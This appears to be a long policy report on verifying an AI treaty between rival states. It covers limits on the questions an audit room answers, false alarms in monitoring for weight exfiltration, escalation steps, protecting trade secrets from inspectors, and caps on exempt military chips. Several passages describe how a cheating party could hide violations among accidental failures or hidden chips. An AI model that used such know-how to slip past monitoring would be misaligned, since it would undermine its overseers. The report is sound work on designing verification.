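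No useful limit on the number of answers can protect a secret that is only one bit long. For example, if the Verifier asked whether an air force used a certain model to plan a named operation, a single "true" would reveal that it had.

### Approving questions as well as answers

The Prover therefore needs a say in the questions. Rowstron notes that the system could easily let the Prover approve each question before the auditor sees it. The parties could apply the same test to questions as to reports, and reject any question that two compliant Provers could answer differently. They would accept "Is this model on the approved list?" if the treaty requires approved models, but would reject the question about the air force unless the treaty forbids that use.

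If the Prover approved questions one at a time, it could block those that might expose it and learn from the rest what the Verifier suspects. A better approach would be for both sides to agree on a list of questions before the treaty takes effect and let the Verifier draw from it on a random schedule. The approval also has to cover the program and its inputs. If the Verifier could put any fingerprint into "Does this model match fingerprint X?", it could test guesses about which secret models a site runs.

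The approved questions should have definite answers. Rowstron tested the auditor on 21 published software projects, first with the paper that described each project and then with the wrong paper. The auditor rejected every wrong paper. But three other questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and of good quality, and 18 of the 63 answers changed between the two runs even though the code was the same. The tests only simulated the protected hardware, and they sent the files to a commercial AI model over the internet. A treaty could not allow the files to leave the site like this, however short the answers were.

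The parties can combine these controls:

| Control | What it limits | What it costs the Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-agreed programs | Questions aimed at unrelated secrets | It has to wait for approval to look for a new kind of violation |
| Fixed message format, with one valid signature per message | Data hidden in wording, length or signatures | It gets no explanation of a failure |
| Rate limit across all sites | Small answers that add up | Smaller samples |
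| Batching at fixed times | Signals in the timing or order of results | Later warning |
| Fault allowance | Deliberate faults | Genuine faults can use up the allowance |
| Joint inspection of outgoing messages | Anything extra in the transmission | The Prover sees every result too |

Batching also helps against deliberate faults. If the audit room reports only daily totals, such as "299 passed, 1 gave no verdict", the Verifier can't see which check failed, which cuts the leak from 8.2 bits to one. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a tolerable rate of faults and investigate any device that exceeds it. The audit room's splitters already allow joint inspection.

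### What a failed check means

When a check fails, the Prover may have cheated, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory, or the software may have made a mistake. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. How serious it is depends on how often honest systems fail.

Software differences can cause many false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed honest answers from four models on a second system, and 41% to 87% of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) had reported a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% for a test that examines each token, though they noted that it would flag ordinary bugs as well as malicious behaviour. Even at 0.01%, 100,000 tokens would produce about ten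 false alarms. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set a version of this test to raise the alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it flagged nearly every series of 250 honest answers.

Their own test keeps a running score, which starts at 1, rises when mismatches are more common than honest operation would explain, and triggers an alarm at 200. An honest system has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, and that figure includes an allowance for poor calibration. In the experiments, no honest series set it off, but the test missed some of the subtler violations. The 1% limit holds only while the software and the mix of requests stay the same as during calibration. Rivals would also have to agree on a sample of honest traffic for calibrating the test.

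Exact replay would remove most of these mismatches. Hardware errors would remain, but they should rarely affect a check. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to 1 or 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues gave a much higher estimate for silent errors of all kinds during training, up to one per 10,000 chip-hours. Even at that rate, if each check covers one chip-minute of work, 300 checks a day would encounter an error about once every five years. A Prover that attributes a failed check to a hardware error every month either has seriously faulty hardware or is hiding something.

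The number of false alarms also grows with the number of sites. This table assumes 300 checks a day at each site, and 60 sites is roughly Epoch AI's count of very large data centres.

| Accidental failures | One site, per year | 60 sites, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 checks | 1,095 | 65,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 657 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 7 |

A commission could examine seven cases a year carefully. If it had 657, or nearly two a day, it would probably dismiss most as malfunctions, and a cheat could rely on this response.

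No court is likely to settle these cases. *SALT II*, a paper in the CIA's archive on verifying missile treaties, observed that no impartial judge had compulsory jurisdiction over the United States and the Soviet Union. It argued that verification should catch cheating on a strategically significant scale rather than try to win technical or legal points. An AI treaty could similarly let the parties close a limited number of cases as unexplained. But if 1 record in 10,000 could fail without consequences, a site serving 17 billion requests a day could hide 1.7 million forbidden ones among them.

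### A ladder of steps

The parties could agree in advance to begin with the steps that disclose least:

| Step | What it can settle | What it discloses | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Whether a machine failed briefly | One more verdict | Nobody |
| Compare with a third party's computer | Whether one side's computer is faulty | Which computer disagreed | Nobody, once both sides have accepted the third party |
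| Check a wider sample | Whether failures recur | The failure rate | The Prover, above an agreed number of checks |
| Managed access, in which people inspect under negotiated limits | What the disputed record contains | Parts of the record, which inspectors will remember | The Prover, if it offers another way to settle the question |
| Political consultation | Whether both sides accept an explanation | Whatever each side chooses to say, perhaps including intelligence | Either side |

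The wider sample can separate accidents from repeated cheating without showing anyone a record. Suppose accidents cause one failure in 10,000 checks, and a cheat also has one false record in 1,000. In 10,000 further checks, an honest Prover would have about one failure and a cheat about 11. If the parties set the limit at five failures, an honest Prover would reach it 0.4% of the time, and a cheat would stay below it 1.5% of the time. The wider sample does not help with a single serious violation, which may never recur, so somebody has to examine the record itself.

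Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover's own employees who know the work could do so first. As a last resort, the Verifier's inspectors could read the code, but that would give up confidentiality. In an emergency, the Verifier could instead demand that the Prover switch off some of its chips during the investigation. A pause protects the records, but stopping 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a cheat cannot build up a large violation from many ambiguous ones. They would start the process with a request for clarification.

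The ladder gives a hostile Verifier a reason to cause failures, since each one could bring its inspectors closer to the secret. A failure that only the Verifier's computer reports should therefore count against that computer's fault allowance and not trigger the next step on the ladder. The Prover might also disown a genuine result. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, designers of earthquake sensors for monitoring nuclear tests worried that a country could disown a signed message by claiming that the official responsible for it had defected and forged it. They therefore designed each sensor to generate its own signing key after both sides had sealed it.

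### What a refusal shows

A Prover may refuse a step because it has broken the treaty or because the record contains a legitimate secret. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make refusal itself a violation.

The strength of that presumption should depend on what the Verifier asked for. Suppose the Verifier initially sees a 10% chance that the Prover is cheating, and a cheating Prover would refuse 90% of the time. An honest Prover has almost no reason to refuse a repeat check. If it would refuse only 1% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 91%. But an honest Prover might refuse half the time if foreign inspectors asked to read a military record, and a refusal would then raise the chance to only 17%.

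The treaty could therefore treat refusal of a repeat check as a violation, but let the Prover decline managed access if it offers a substitute, such as a new program that tests the disputed point inside the audit room and returns a single answer. A Prover that rejects every substitute has a much weaker claim to be protecting a legitimate secret.

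## Protecting developers' trade secrets from inspectors

Under managed access, people enter a company's building when no program can settle a dispute. A treaty would also need people for routine work such as counting chips, installing cameras and examining seals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections could begin immediately, while most technical methods need years of research. It also suggests interviewing staff. But inspectors remember what they see after they leave, whereas an information barrier can erase its data after each measurement.

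### What a visitor could remember

| Secret | Who would want it | Could an inspector memorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who wants the finished model | No |
| Training recipe | Rival developers | Most of the important settings |
| Data sources | Rivals, and copyright owners considering a lawsuit | The suppliers' names and rough proportions, but not the data |
| Unreleased results | Rivals and investors | Yes, often in one sentence |
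| Customer traffic | Intelligence services and the customers' competitors | Customers' names and a few striking requests |

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, but its basic design fits on one line: 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, with 128 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and a peak learning rate of 0.00008. Meta published these figures. If it had kept them secret, an inspector who saw them on a screen could have written them down from memory that evening. An inspector could just as easily remember which methods had failed. A developer that learns a rival dropped a method after six months can avoid spending six months on it too.

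The devices in the earlier sections mostly protect the weights and the traffic, which are too big to memorise. Inspectors can memorise recipes and results, so protecting those depends more on where inspectors go and whom they talk to. A data centre is often far from the offices where researchers work, so an inspector who counts chips may never see the researchers' whiteboards.

Inspectors would also be only one of several threats to trade secrets. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that cyber intrusions and insiders could already give Chinese companies access to models, algorithmic secrets and training data. A state with a spy on a developer's research staff would learn little more by sending an inspector to examine the server racks.

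### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies said the companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of proxies and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

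The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. In November, Republican chairmen likewise concluded in a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Some details in the advisory don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after that period, and R1 came out in January 2025.

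China rejected the whole accusation without addressing the details about particular models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation.

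A paying customer can distill a model from abroad, without an inspection. Verdicts would be useless for distillation, since a year of them amounts to only kilobytes. But the stored traffic behind those verdicts contains the model's answers to real customers, already sorted into requests and replies, and a rival could train on it directly. Inspectors should therefore never have unsupervised access to the storage drives. Even perfect controls on the drives may not reassure an American company that believes the Verifier's own companies have been copying its models for two years.

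### How chemical inspectors work around secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, raised the same fear among chemical companies, which also depend on trade secrets. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have lawful uses in products such as pesticides, plastics and ink. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore inspects private factories as well as military sites.

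Companies send declarations through their governments, and more dangerous chemicals require more detail. For the most widely traded chemicals on the treaty's lists, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year declares its output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. An inspector then checks that the plant is consistent with its declaration and is not making any of the more dangerous listed chemicals.

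The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex allows the OPCW to require only "the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. A government can reject an individual inspector in advance. On site, the inspectors ask the hosts to take any photographs, and within 24 hours of finishing they give the hosts their preliminary findings and copies of the data they plan to take away. Their chemical analyser can run in a "blinded" mode that shows only matches with listed chemicals, much as an information barrier shows only a light.

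Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that these inspections can start at very short notice and that the inspected state cannot refuse them. The state can still manage access by covering equipment, logging off computers, removing papers, limiting analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, and having inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

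The annex protects companies least after a leak. The OPCW's head can discipline an inspector and, for a serious breach, waive the inspector's immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose process leaked would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

Chemical companies accepted this system partly because they had helped to write it. Industry representatives advised negotiators during the 1980s and early 1990s, and several governments rehearsed inspections at working plants before the text was final. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1997, the main American trade association lobbied for it. The companies also had money at stake, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that staying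 out could cost American firms $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. An AI treaty would probably need a similar reward, such as the right to buy chips or sell services in other member countries.

The record since then is good, with gaps. The OPCW has carried out thousands of industry inspections, and no major case of an inspector passing a company's process to a competitor has become public, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the competitor would keep quiet about it. The known failures concerned political secrets. In 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. Two years later the OPCW found that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality duties in a dispute over its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma,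 Syria. Secrecy agreements did not stop them because they believed they had a good reason to break them. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so managed access is untested between governments that are openly accusing each other.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for checking compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which its negotiator said "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

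Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concerns about proprietary information, but these are unlikely to have been decisive. American drug companies did oppose routine visits. A production strain or a purification step can be very valuable, and an inspector could carry off a sample of the strain on a sleeve. But the Senate had accepted inspections of the chemical industry only four years earlier, and European governments with large drug companies of their own were ready to work from the draft.

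*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists biodefence and export controls alongside commercial confidentiality among the disputes that made the talks fail. The evidence on biodefence is strong. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret defensive projects, including a test model of a Soviet-style germ bomb. Visits might have exposed such work and started an argument over whether it was legal.

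The United States also objected that the protocol would not catch cheats, and it was partly right. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Counting stocks also reveals far less about microbes than about chemicals, because a culture that doubles every hour grows about a thousandfold in ten hours. To protect secrets, the draft gave the host the final say on access during routine visits, which limited what visitors could find. Doubts about effectiveness and fear for secrets therefore reinforced each other, and together with concerns about biodefence they explain the American decision better than trade secrets alone.

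Daley considers AI computing easier to verify than biotechnology but harder than missiles in fixed silos, which are comparatively easy to recognise and watch from outside. Large clusters are visible and depend on chips from a few suppliers, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence analysts in the same week. Inspectors can therefore count chips more easily than they can judge what the chips are used for. As in biotechnology, judging use would expose the building's lawful secrets to them.

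### What domestic law protects

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A neutral plan for choosing sites can justify the warrant, even without evidence against that business, so random selection, which already hides the Verifier's suspicions, would also make routine AI inspections easier to defend in court. When the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, it required an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the owner refused consent, and a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. A rival state that wanted a challenge inspection might therefore have to show an American judge some of its intelligence if the owner refused.

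The Senate also barred sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories for analysis. If every country did the same, each Prover would control the laboratory that tested its own samples. The parties to an AI treaty should settle such conditions before signing it.

Several US laws punish leaks, and each has a hole that matters here:

- The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn at work, with up to a year in prison. It does not cover a foreign inspector.
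- The Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. A treaty that gives inspectors immunity would block the prosecution until somebody waived it.
- The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets companies sue over stolen secrets, but exempts lawful activity by American government bodies.

The Constitution also offers a remedy, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A government that discloses them after promising confidentiality may therefore owe compensation. Congress applied this idea to chemical inspections by letting companies sue the United States for losses that an OPCW inspector caused. The government can then try to recover the money from the foreigners responsible. This is the best existing model for AI, because a company can sue in its own country's courts and does not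 have to track down a foreign defendant. None of these laws gives companies a general right to keep inspectors out to protect secrets. Toner goes further and argues that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that could help governments.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data, and requires them to protect trade secrets and source code and to delete the data once they no longer need them. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts, and can request access to source code. The confidentiality duties suit a regulator that works alone, but a treaty may need records that the parties can reopen years later. The deletion rule fits badly with that need unless the company keeps the records and the authority holds only cryptographic commitments to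 them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In 2026 American developers began admitting outsiders voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. The essay compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes station inside banks. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. An Axios article, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), summed up its terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

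*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes putting embedded evaluators into law as one of five principles. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

The first trial shows how much access a company will allow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A treaty should copy this arrangement, since the Verifier would at least know how far it can rely on a finding.

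METR also protects what its staff learn, using six levels of secrecy described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake, but it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A treaty inspectorate that gathered secrets from every developer would attract much stronger attackers, so it should hold as little as it can.

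Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Funding is another concern, since Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for similar work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares while leading the race it proposes to slow.

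METR's published work partly answers the complaints in Gyges. In its review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models it examined were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left out that finding. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR could publish its disagreement but could not require Anthropic to act on it.

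*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a different objection. Companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so the public would be relying on the evaluator's private judgement. It would help if developers stated specific safety claims and evaluators publicly reported whether they hold, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. The problem is much smaller for a treaty with a definite rule, because "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations" is already a claim an inspector can test.

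Redaction would hurt a treaty more than it would hurt domestic regulation. After METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, refused because the redacted information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. A company that withholds evidence from a friendly country's parliament would certainly not show it to a rival government. Embedded evaluators could help an American regulator supervise American companies, but their reports would be at most supporting evidence between rival states.

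### Rules for inspectors at an AI site

Chemical managed access translates fairly directly:

| At a chemical plant | At an AI site |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Keep the inspection route out of research offices |
| Cover equipment and log off computers | Cover cable layouts and blank the monitoring screens |
| Test only for listed chemicals | Let the audit room answer only agreed questions |
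| Let inspectors choose buildings at random | Let inspectors choose racks at random |
| Admit a single inspector to the most sensitive area | Admit a single inspector to a disputed record |

The cheapest protection is to separate the inspected chips from the rest of the company, with their own entrance, network and staff. These employees should know how to run the machines but little about the models, so that they have less to give away if inspectors interview them.

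The company should see every message, including the inspectors' notes, before it leaves, and have a short period, perhaps two days, to object. It should not be able to edit the verdict. If it removes anything else, the report should record the removal, as METR's reviews do. Daley calls this kind of control "filterability" and wants it built into the system, so that the inspected party can check what the Verifier collected, kept and disclosed. But Daley admits that no such safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies infer by combining the results with other sources.

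States should vet inspectors and be able to reject a few without giving reasons. An unlimited right to reject would let a Prover keep refusing inspectors until it got one it liked. Rotating inspectors keeps them from growing too close to a company, but replacing a team of ten every year means that 50 people know how the site operates after five years. Moving the same people between competing developers is worse, because they bring knowledge of one company's methods to its competitor. Inspectors should serve a fixed term of a few years at one company's sites and then stop inspecting that industry.

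Inspectors should also face a paid ban of a year or two on working for any AI developer, which would cover the period when most recipes are valuable. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreement forbids disclosure, but an engineer could still use a remembered result at a new employer without disclosing it. Legislation would have to impose the ban, because private contracts may not be enough in California, where several leading developers are based. The state generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

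A treaty could set payments for proven breaches of procedure, such as an unlogged message or a missing notebook, and pay larger sums where a company can show its losses. Compensation should not depend on proving that a rival used the secret, since the rival can usually say that its own researchers had the same idea. Member states would contribute to a compensation fund, and a standing panel with technical experts would hear claims in private. The company could bring a claim itself rather than wait for its government to act.

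A developer's secrets may also leak through its own government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, national officials collect companies' declarations and escort the inspectors. An official who escorted inspectors through one AI developer could later advise a state-backed competitor, or join it. Escorts should therefore agree to the same secrecy and employment rules as the inspectors, and wait outside the audit room. Companies could send their encrypted records directly to that room rather than through a ministry. The host government would have to answer for a company's violation, so it should receive the verdict at the same time as the Verifier and in the same few words.

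## Covering classified military and intelligence computing

A fund can compensate a company for a leaked trade secret, but money would not help a defence ministry whose rival had learned its war plans. Classified computing is also harder to check because more of it is secret. A commercial data centre can be publicly known as long as its contents stay private, whereas a government may also want to hide a classified site's existence, location, size and periods of heavy use.

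Most of the checks described so far would give away some of this. The engineers who install and repair a network tap learn the site's address. A signing key that first appears in March suggests that a site opened in March. If a site's messages stop during a crisis, the Verifier might guess that the military has moved the site's chips to urgent work. Intelligence agencies have an even stronger reason to keep inspectors out, because their machines may hold messages intercepted from the Verifier's own government.

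### How armed forces get frontier AI

Armed forces increasingly run the same models as everyone else. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The networks are rated Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive work. The Pentagon evidently doesn't regard every figure about scale as secret, since it disclosed that more than 1.3 million of its people had used its official AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months.

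Outsiders know less about the Chinese military, and the best public evidence is a year or more old. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, and found that the winners included universities and young private companies as well as state-owned arms makers. The military also uses models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science had turned Meta's Llama into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. In 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Procurement records show what units wanted to buy, which may differ from what they use.

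A supplier's records are a poor basis for verification because a military unit can download a public model and run it on its own chips without a contract with the developer. A treaty would therefore have to track the chips. A classified site that ran an unmodified commercial model could use the model's hash to show that the model was on an approved list. Once the military trained the model further on classified data, the site would need another way to show compliance.

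### What happened when a supplier set limits

Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that Anthropic is missing from the Pentagon's list because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the following timeline from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept this term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

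Anthropic sued, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

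The dispute is good evidence that this administration won't let a supplier decide which lawful military uses are acceptable, but we can infer little from it about how the United States would respond to a treaty. Anthropic's terms would have restricted only the United States, whereas a treaty would also restrict China. American governments have also signed treaties limiting their weapons without letting the manufacturers set any limits.

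The court's reasoning strengthens the case for equipment that can report violations but cannot block them. A government that worries about an American company's influence over a model on its networks would worry far more about a device that let a rival state switch off its chips.

### Four ways to treat classified sites

| Option | What the Verifier learns | What it protects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
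| Full exemption | Nothing | Every military secret | A state can carry out forbidden training at any site it calls military |
| Declared exemption with a cap on chips | The total number of exempt chips | Locations, activity and models | A cap set too high leaves room for a forbidden run |
| Isolated sites that release only a compliance statement | Whether the chips kept to the rule, and how many there are | Locations, activity and models, if the equipment works | The military has years alone with the equipment to defeat it |
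| The same checks everywhere | Verdicts on sampled work, and probably locations | The contents of the records, if the audit room works | A single failure could expose military secrets, and states may refuse to join |

A full exemption for classified computing would probably be the easiest to negotiate, but it would defeat most treaties. Several developers of frontier models supply the Pentagon. If the exemption covered any work for a military customer, a government could order its largest forbidden training run from one of these developers. An exemption should therefore cover a fixed stock of chips, regardless of the customer.

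At the other extreme, applying identical checks to military and civilian computing would leave states no reason to relabel civilian work as military. The United States and Russia accepted something close to this under New START, although the host could cover the reentry vehicles that inspectors counted. But those inspectors left after each visit, and they could count warheads without seeing inside them. An audit room would stay on the site permanently and handle the military records themselves.

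*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise. The draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Military and intelligence sites would have to show that they weren't doing dangerous AI work, but they could use more automated checks and receive fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that states may see treating sites differently as unfair. The complaint would be strongest if one party kept 40% of its computing in classified sites and the other only 5%.

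### How much an exempt stock could train

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations and exempts 20,000 military chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they could perform

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations,

which is 70% of the limit. In a year they could reach 2.5 × 10^26, two and a half times the limit. If these were H100s, they would be only about an eighth of one per cent of the world's AI computing, so an exemption that sounds trivial can still cover the whole of a forbidden run.

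Negotiators therefore have to work backwards from the treaty's limit. If *L* is the limit, *r* is the useful speed of one chip and *t* is the longest run they want to rule out, the exempt stock must contain fewer than

*N* = *L* ÷ (*r* × *t*)

chips. This table sets *t* at one year.

| Treaty's limit on training | Time 20,000 exempt chips need to reach it | Largest safe exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 145 days | About 7,900 chips |
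| 10^25 | 14 days | About 790 |
| 10^24, the limit Scher and colleagues propose | 35 hours | About 79 |

Even these caps are generous. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the 7,900-chip cap to about 3,200. Newer chips are faster, so the treaty should set the cap in units of computing power, such as H100-equivalents. The cap also has to cover all of a state's agencies together. Otherwise, its army, navy and intelligence service could each claim a full allowance and combine the allowances.

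An exempt site could also start with a lawful model. If that model had already used 9 × 10^25 operations, 20,000 chips could supply the remaining 10^25 in two weeks. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of models that predate the treaty. The same 20,000 chips would reach that limit in about three and a half hours, so a cap on the number of exempt chips could not enforce it alone and still leave the military enough chips to be useful.

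A cap of a few thousand chips might still cover much current military use. The Pentagon reported "tens of millions" of prompts on GenAI.mil in five months. If that means 50 million prompts with answers of 1,000 tokens each, the average load is under 4,000 tokens a second, which two chips could handle at the speed Cankaya assumes for a large site. Agents and busy hours would raise the load a great deal, but a thousand times as much work would still need only about 2,000 chips. The cap would constrain the military if it wanted to train its own large models or run agents on a much larger scale.

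### Checking the cap from outside

The Verifier can check a capped exemption by accounting for all the other chips, without entering a classified site. Suppose chip makers' records show that a state has acquired a million chips. Inspectors find 975,000 in civilian data centres and confirm that another 5,000 were destroyed. The remaining 20,000 should be the exempt stock.

The weakness is that a small percentage error in the total number of chips can be as big as the exemption. If the total is uncertain by 1%, the state could have 10,000 more chips than it declared, half as many again as the exemption allows. Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment to give the Verifier a second estimate. They also suggest checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

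Satellites would help less. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A state could spread an illegal stock of chips over many small buildings, although slower connections between buildings would make training less efficient.

A state might also report chips as lost and move them to a secret site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that this excuse is believable only if chips do go missing fairly often. The parties could make the excuse less believable by investigating every loss and counting missing chips against the exemption until they are found.

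### An isolated site that releases one statement

A military that needs more chips than a safe cap allows could put the extra ones under guarantee processors, the secure devices that sit beside AI chips and check their work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that armed forces with these devices could make verified claims about how they trained their models, or show that a model lacks abilities that would threaten other states. *International Security Applications* has a similar proposal for sensitive facilities such as biology laboratories, which could show that they were analysing their data but not using it to train powerful models. This would also require measures to stop anyone from moving the data elsewhere for processing.

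Neither paper sets out a full procedure for a military site with no outside network connection, but one could work like this:

1. Before installation, both governments register the devices' keys. The military doesn't say where any device will go.
2. At the end of each month, every device signs a statement that its chips kept to the rule.
3. The military carries the statements to one place, where another guarantee processor checks them.
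4. That processor releases a single message of fixed length on a fixed date, which covers all the sites together.

The rival would learn the total number of devices and receive about one bit a month, but it wouldn't learn how many sites there were, which were busy or when any of them opened.

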